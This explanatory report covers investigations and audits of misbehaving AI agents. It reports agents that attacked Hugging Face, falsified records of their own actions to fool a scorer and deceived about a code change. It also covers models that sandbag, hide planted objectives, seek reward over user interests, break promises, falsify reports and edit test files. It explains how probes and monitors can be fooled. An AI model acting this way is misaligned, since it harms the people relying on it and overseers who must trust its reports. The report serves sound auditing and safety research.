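Agents frequently wrote about getting around automatic security checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions, again to fool the scorer. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified some entries. The cases it noticed were all small and fairly obvious experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones. At least 20% of agents expressed a clear interest in such tampering. An earlier count using looser criteria gave about 50%, so any estimate of how common a motive is depends heavily on the investigator's criteria.

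The agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, and a separate search found no plans to do so. METR is not sure why the agents expected the scorer to ignore their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models may have learned that nobody grades that text. If so, a model that expects its reasoning to count against it could lack the candour that made this investigation possible. Future models may learn to expect this just from published accounts of the investigation.

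### Testing whether the records were complete

Any claim about what most agents wanted depends on having transcripts from most of them. On its second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see what was missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI later found six. It then ran a larger version of the same test and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

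OpenAI had first said that assembling a fuller set would take much more time. After this result, it provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time it selected every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board, which left it less room to choose what to share.

The team repeated the test with 100 new messages. For 93 of them, an AI agent found the exact action that wrote the message. For another six, it identified an agent in the dataset as the likely or certain author, but the action was missing or the AI agent could not find it. It failed to trace the remaining message. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The records captured a little over 90% because some transcripts had gaps or ended early.

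The sample supports the figure of "over 95%" but not a much higher one. If the dataset had lacked the agents that wrote 5% of messages, a random sample of 100 would still have included at most one untraceable message about 4% of the time. The test also started from the main message board, so it could not detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same internal system, and the investigators' own searches suggested that little communication took place outside it.

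The investigators also needed to know the order of events to say that agents attacked Hugging Face *after* they could produce the flags. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated other times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

This is probably the part of the investigation most worth copying. A sample of 100 messages showed that the developer's selection was inadequate, gave the developer a reason to provide more, and led to new findings. The team learned about the falsified entries only on its third visit. If it had stopped after the second, it would have understated the concealment.

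### The problem of AI analysts

Even complete records would be too long for anyone to read in full. If each of the 1,300 transcripts contained only a million tokens (many contained several million), a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

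These analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only a fraction of them. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

Bias is a greater problem than carelessness when the question is about motives. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change an innocent description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning,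 because other agents had approved the change.

The analysts may also have lied. They were instances of the same model that had taken part in the attack, and the transcripts they were reading showed agents persuading one another to cooperate. The investigators caught no lies but are not confident that they would have. This possibility most weakens the reassuring findings. A human can check a report that agents lied to the scorer by looking up the passage, but checking a report that agents almost never tried to deceive people would mean reading everything the analyst had passed over. An early search for deception had missed the falsified entries.

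Commenters in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked whether the team could have used another company's model, and the published report doesn't settle this. A different model might also make mistakes, but it would be less likely to have the same sympathies. Investigators could also plant transcripts that contain known deception and count how many the analysts find. If the analysts found 45 out of 50, readers would have some idea of how far to trust a report that found no deception.

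Human readers introduce their own bias. One of the investigators said in the discussion that excitement seemed common in the agents' reasoning, but that the team had been more likely to look at moments when an agent had just made a breakthrough. People remember vivid lines from such moments, and those lines may not be typical.

### What the agreement left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested one of the seven, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. It had, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

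Under the agreement, the investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how OpenAI could correct it, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances. The team could therefore attribute the attack to the benchmark but not to training. OpenAI staff told the team that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggests that the benchmark was not the whole cause. Even if OpenAI did not intend it, a reader could easily conclude that a better benchmark would have prevented the attack.

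OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought in the public report, down from more than 100 in the private version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased other passages in curly brackets and marked the words they were unsure about. This was honest, but paraphrasing resolves some of the ambiguity that readers would want to judge for themselves. "Help the board" could express loyalty to other agents or a plan to get something back from them, and a paraphrase may favour one reading.

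Critics in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected most to the investigation's narrow scope and lack of access to the main model. One said nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite investigators again. Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data, and that the report was far better than OpenAI's account alone. Both sides have a point, because the team was able to contradict OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, but OpenAI decided which further questions the team could ask.

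### METR's proposal for finding root causes

METR published a proposal for much fuller investigations the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would systematically log cases of misbehaviour and examine the most serious ones in depth, and independent researchers would lead or thoroughly review those investigations.

Investigators would first establish what had happened and what the agents might have done in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address it. METR also suggests *ablation* tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the resulting behaviour changes.

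The Hugging Face investigation provided only part of this:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 with raw reasoning, some with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Ablation tests, for the deepest investigations | None |
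| A judgement of the planned fixes | Outside the agreed scope |

Investigators could learn more about the invoice agent from an ablation test than from a search of its training data. If an agent trained without the rewarded deletions left failing tests alone, they would have good evidence that those deletions caused the behavior. Such a test could be very expensive for a leading model, so they would probably have to repeat only a late stage of training or use a smaller model.

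METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

### The comparison with air crashes

METR's proposal still relies on developers to cooperate. Common Dreams reports a stronger demand from Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI. They note that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine AI systems, and work with outside experts such as METR. They would model it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes and can issue subpoenas.

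Some features of the NTSB would address weaknesses in the OpenAI investigation. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records after an accident, whether or not anyone has sued. Manufacturers can contribute expertise, but the board decides the scope and writes the findings. It looks for a probable cause instead of assigning blame, and US law bars claimants from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule could make AI developers more frank, though it would also deny injured people useful evidence.

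The analogy with flight recorders is weaker in other respects. Flight recorders are designed to survive a crash and stay beyond the pilots' control, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records. Investigators would therefore need logs that the agents cannot access. They could also rerun a model hundreds of times if the developer has kept it, whereas nobody can fly a crashed plane again. OpenAI said it had encrypted its main model, not that it had deleted it, so a body with legal powers might still be able to order those tests.

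Arnold and Llerena accept that the breach was not as severe as a plane crash. Lawmakers would have to decide which incidents were serious enough to investigate and find staff in a field with few qualified people. The NTSB often takes a year or more to determine a cause, and by then a developer may have replaced the model several times. But the board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, and an AI investigator could do the same while it continued to look for a cause in the model's training.

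## Looking for motives in weights, activations and training records

A model can act on something that never appears in its written reasoning, so someone who has only the transcripts can miss it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic, which monitored Claude Opus 4.8's activations. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitoring found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

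### What each method takes in and returns

As a model reads or writes, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that turns one such list into a score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the *a*'s are the activations, and the auditor chooses the *w*'s and *b* so that the score separates two sets of labelled examples. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built a deception probe by telling models to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, adding a true or false statement, and fitting the formula to separate the activations for the honest examples from those for the dishonest ones. The auditor can then use the probe to score each token in a new transcript. A high score may mean that the model is being deceptive, or only that the text resembles the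 dishonest examples in some other way.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild each list of activations from a few patterns, called *features*, out of a very large dictionary. Another AI system reads the passages where a feature is active and writes a short label for it. The auditor puts in a transcript and gets back a list of labelled features, which may suggest a motive that nobody had thought of. But the labels are guesses, and training an autoencoder for a new model takes a lot of work.

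In *steering*, the auditor changes a model's activations and observes how it behaves. To steer a model towards honesty, for example, the auditor subtracts its activations on dishonest answers from those on honest answers, then adds the difference to its activations as it runs. This can show whether a pattern affects behaviour or merely accompanies it. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. That suggests the model had been using the representation to earn reward, although strong steering can also make a model perform worse in general.

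An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations. The auditor supplies the activations and a question, such as what that model is trying to do, and gets an answer in words. The answer is easy to read, but it may be a guess and is hard to check.

Training records can help an auditor find out where a tendency came from. The auditor can compare checkpoints by running the same tests on copies of the model from different points in training to see when its behaviour changed. The auditor can also search the training data by describing a type of behaviour and retrieving matching examples or graded attempts, with their rewards.

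Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes adding a log of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response. Staff who see alarming reasoning from a model may add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Each change can be sensible, but the combined effect of enough changes is hard to distinguish from that of penalising the reasoning directly, which can teach a model to hide its intentions.

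### The invoice agent from the inside

An auditor with the invoice agent's weights could use a deception probe to study its false report. Suppose the auditor runs the probe on 200 episodes in which the agent deleted tests without permission and then reported that all tests passed, and the probe's score crosses the alarm threshold in 140 of them.

That number is hard to interpret without a comparison, so the auditor stages another 200 episodes in which the engineer has said that the three tests are obsolete and can be deleted. The agent writes the same report, which is now true. If the probe flags only 12 of these episodes, it is separating false reports from true ones, but if it flags 130, it is probably reacting to any mention of deleted tests.

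A count of 12 would be evidence against the agent having misread the request, because an agent that thought it had permission should represent its report in much the same way in both sets. The count would not show whether the agent was pursuing a passing score or trying to deceive the engineer, because the agent could register its report as false in either case.

The auditor could look for a cause in training by comparing checkpoints. Suppose the agent deletes tests in 1%, 2%, 11% and 13% of runs at four successive checkpoints. The rate jumps between the second and third, so the auditor asks for the graded attempts from that part of training. Apollo Research suggests starting with narrow slices like this so that the developer has to share only a little of its data.

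The auditor finds 600 attempts in that slice that deleted tests and earned full reward. But how much the model learned from them depends on what its other attempts earned. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each task several times, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its *advantage*:

advantage = reward − average reward of all attempts at that task

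If one of eight attempts deletes the tests and earns a reward of 1 while the other seven fail and earn 0, the deletion has an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, so training pushes the model strongly towards it. If all eight attempts earn 1, the advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the deletion. The auditor needs the rewards for every attempt at those tasks, because a count of rewarded deletions alone could be badly misleading. If the advantages are large, the next step would be an ablation test of the kind METR proposed.

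### Hunting for planted behaviour

Researchers test these methods with *auditing games*, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an influential game in 2025 with a model that pursued whatever it thought its graders preferred and had learned to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This was encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access contributes. The game also included no harmless models, so it did not test how often teams would wrongly accuse one.

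Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, included harmless models in their game on sandbagging later that year. A red team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. A blue team of three or four people had to identify those two. It had the weights from the start, but for the first 160 person-hours it could only read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. For another 80 person-hours, it could also train the models.

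| Model | What it did | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, after 160 person-hours | After 240 person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

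The blue team classified one model correctly before it could train them and two afterwards. At the halfway point it said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. (The high figures may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers.)

Black-box methods did badly. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Trying different prompts to bring out hidden ability gave misleading results, because some harmless models improved more than Cedar did, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, Taylor and colleagues had found that transcripts and prompts were enough to catch one of two sandbagging models without any false accusations, but these methods failed when the red team made a serious effort to defeat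 them.

The deception probes were better. Cedar scored high across many tests, more consistently than any other model. But the blue team had reasons to doubt the probes and did not trust them enough to act on them. Double negatives raised the scores of Baobab, a harmless model. Oak's probe failed a basic check because its scores did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform. Maple looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when researchers later used a larger set.

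Training worked best. The blue team trained every model except Yew, which it had no time for, on a single correct answer from a stronger model and measured how much each improved. Cedar improved so much on so many tests that the team changed its mind about it. Oak would have improved by about 35 percentage points on hacking tasks, but the team ran out of time before trying this. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training mainly as a way to remove sandbagging, whether or not anyone can prove it was there. This helps an auditor measure a model's ability, but it gives little evidence of why the model held back.

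After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on Cedar and Oak and found features labelled as relating to programming errors and hedging, which might have helped the blue team. But the most active feature in the original, harmless model was labelled as explaining a refusal to do something unethical, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. An auditor could easily have taken that as a sign of sandbagging.

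### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 14 planted behaviours, each in four versions of a model. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to disclose it.

The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with its target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten guesses described the planted behaviour.

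| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated black-box auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with words the agent chose. All three are black-box tools, and they did better than any tool that used activations.

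How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers trained the target. On the easiest models, which learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from conversations, with the same training against confession, they made almost no difference. With stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Activation oracles and one form of steering were the most useful, while sparse autoencoders helped little on average.

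In some cases, though, a white-box tool made a large difference. On one of the models that criticised proposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations by chatting alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. The best black-box tools still did slightly better, at 15 of 16. No white-box tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. User sampling with the helper revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on two of the models, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

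Much of the problem was that the agent used its tools poorly, so a better investigator might get more from the same evidence. One set of models responded to impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected, which is close to what the invoice agent did. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. When it had the honesty steering tool, it wasted time on false confessions, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

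The black-box tools also needed more than ordinary customer access. A developer may not let outsiders write the start of a model's answer or bypass the chat format, so an auditor should ask for both. These permissions would be much easier to grant than access to the weights.

AuditBench gives strong reason not to assume that deeper access always makes an auditor more successful. But it tests whether an auditor can name a behaviour, and models often display their behaviour in ordinary conversation. Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access partly because it helps auditors check whether a model does the right thing for the right reason. AuditBench does not test this, since an agent could score perfectly without explaining what causes any of the behaviours.

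### Planted and natural motives

Success with planted behaviours may not carry over to real ones, which develop over a long training process that nobody designed to produce them. Planted behaviours may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural tendency may be more spread out. A model trained to underperform until it is given a password may also be easier to unlock than one that has worked out its own reasons to underperform.

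They may also be harder to find. The red team trained Cedar to underperform without thinking about it, so its reasoning contained no plan to read. A real model might have to work out when to hold back and how to do it convincingly. Cedar may not even have represented itself as deliberately underperforming, which would make probes less effective than on a model that did.

Researchers have tried to meet this objection by planting behaviours in several ways, as AuditBench does. The ranking of the tools changed with the training method, which partly confirms the problem. Researchers can also study models in which nobody planted anything, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. That removes the artificiality, but leaves no known right answer to check the results against. If Anthropic's monitor found grader awareness in 5% of episodes, the true figure could be 2% or 20%.

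These experiments therefore don't imply that an auditor would find 58% of the hidden motives in a commercial model. They are more useful for showing how audit methods can fail. If double negatives can cause a probe to give wrong results in a model with a planted motive, an auditor should check for similar errors in a commercial model.

### How o3 changed during training

Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a series of checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 to measure *reward-seeking*, a natural tendency to do whatever the grader seems to reward. This is hard to see from outside because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

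Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model was following its grader by changing what it believed the grader preferred. They trained two copies of a checkpoint, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader.

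They took this elaborate approach because, when they simply stated a grader's preference in the prompt, models sometimes recognised a test and chose the answer that would look good. They also made the grader's preferences conflict with somebody else's, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may assume that users like it too.

The researchers compared four checkpoints, with 36 specially trained copies of each, on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law as training went on. The model's preferences changed much less when the grader was not involved. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

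The next experiment involved breaking a promise, which is more serious than coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
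|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the early checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled. The same belief made the late checkpoint's odds nearly 70 times as high ((0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68). A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint's 9% is as important as its 87%. An auditor who tested it while it believed the grader rewarded honesty would have found it more honest than the early checkpoint. An ordinary honesty test would not have revealed how heavily its good behaviour depended on what it believed the grader would reward.

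Outsiders could not have discovered this trend from the final model, because it has no record of how earlier versions behaved. If they had enough freedom to train that model, they could have measured its reward-seeking once, but not whether its original training had increased it. Apollo's researchers depended on OpenAI for the checkpoints, and an OpenAI employee did most of the training, so the work was a collaboration rather than an independent audit.

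The study has other limits. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate for the o3 that customers used. The study covers one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. If the method found nothing in another model, the reason might be that the new beliefs had not taken hold. Training on the documents might also have changed the model in unintended ways, but that would not easily explain why the effect grew between checkpoints given the same treatment, and the researchers found no good alternative explanation.

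Apollo Research argues that outsiders should routinely examine checkpoints. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and then learn to hide them, so that tests of the final version find nothing. Apollo is very uncertain how likely this is, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself. But the o3 results make its argument more convincing, because they show a real tendency becoming much stronger during training.

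### When the weights stay with the developer

Outsiders who cannot get a developer's weights can study an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download, and give it similar training. Redwood Research did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, rewarding them for code that passed tests. Both learned to edit the test files, much as the invoice agent did. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model followed the grader when choosing between two styles of code. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi.

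This is good evidence that rewarding a model for tampering with tests can make it care more about graders in general. But the same kind of training had a far larger effect on one model than on the other, so an auditor using these models as substitutes could not use either figure to predict what had happened in the invoice agent. The documents described an OpenAI grader, which may explain some of the difference, but an auditor comparing an open model with a closed one would have similar mismatches. Open models are most useful for developing a method or finding out whether an explanation is possible. In October 2026, Apollo Research also published a study of natural behaviour in an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which sometimes considers how its actions in training affect its future behaviour.

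Alternatively, the developer can run the tools on its own model. An auditor can send a fixed set of tests to run on the developer's checkpoints, or instructions for an AI system to score the training data, and the developer sends back the results. The results are then about the model being audited, and most of the developer's secrets stay protected. The remote interfaces described earlier would let auditors run some of the analysis themselves. Goodfire is already working with model internals inside OpenAI, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

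Auditors can't follow up on a finding if they see only the developer's summary of it. If the developer had reported only that Maple's probe score was high, nobody outside could have discovered that the comparison set was too small. Apollo Research expects auditors to almost always need some raw training data to write good scoring instructions. It suggests that the developer return only the highest-scoring examples, or those on which different scoring models disagree. That would help to catch false alarms, but not behaviour that every scoring model had missed.

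Auditors must also trust the developer's results, as they must with a remote interface. They could partly test these by asking the developer to run the same probe on a few models with planted behaviours that only the auditors know about. If the developer correctly identified those behaviours, the auditors would have more reason to trust its handling of the probe, though not its choice of checkpoint.
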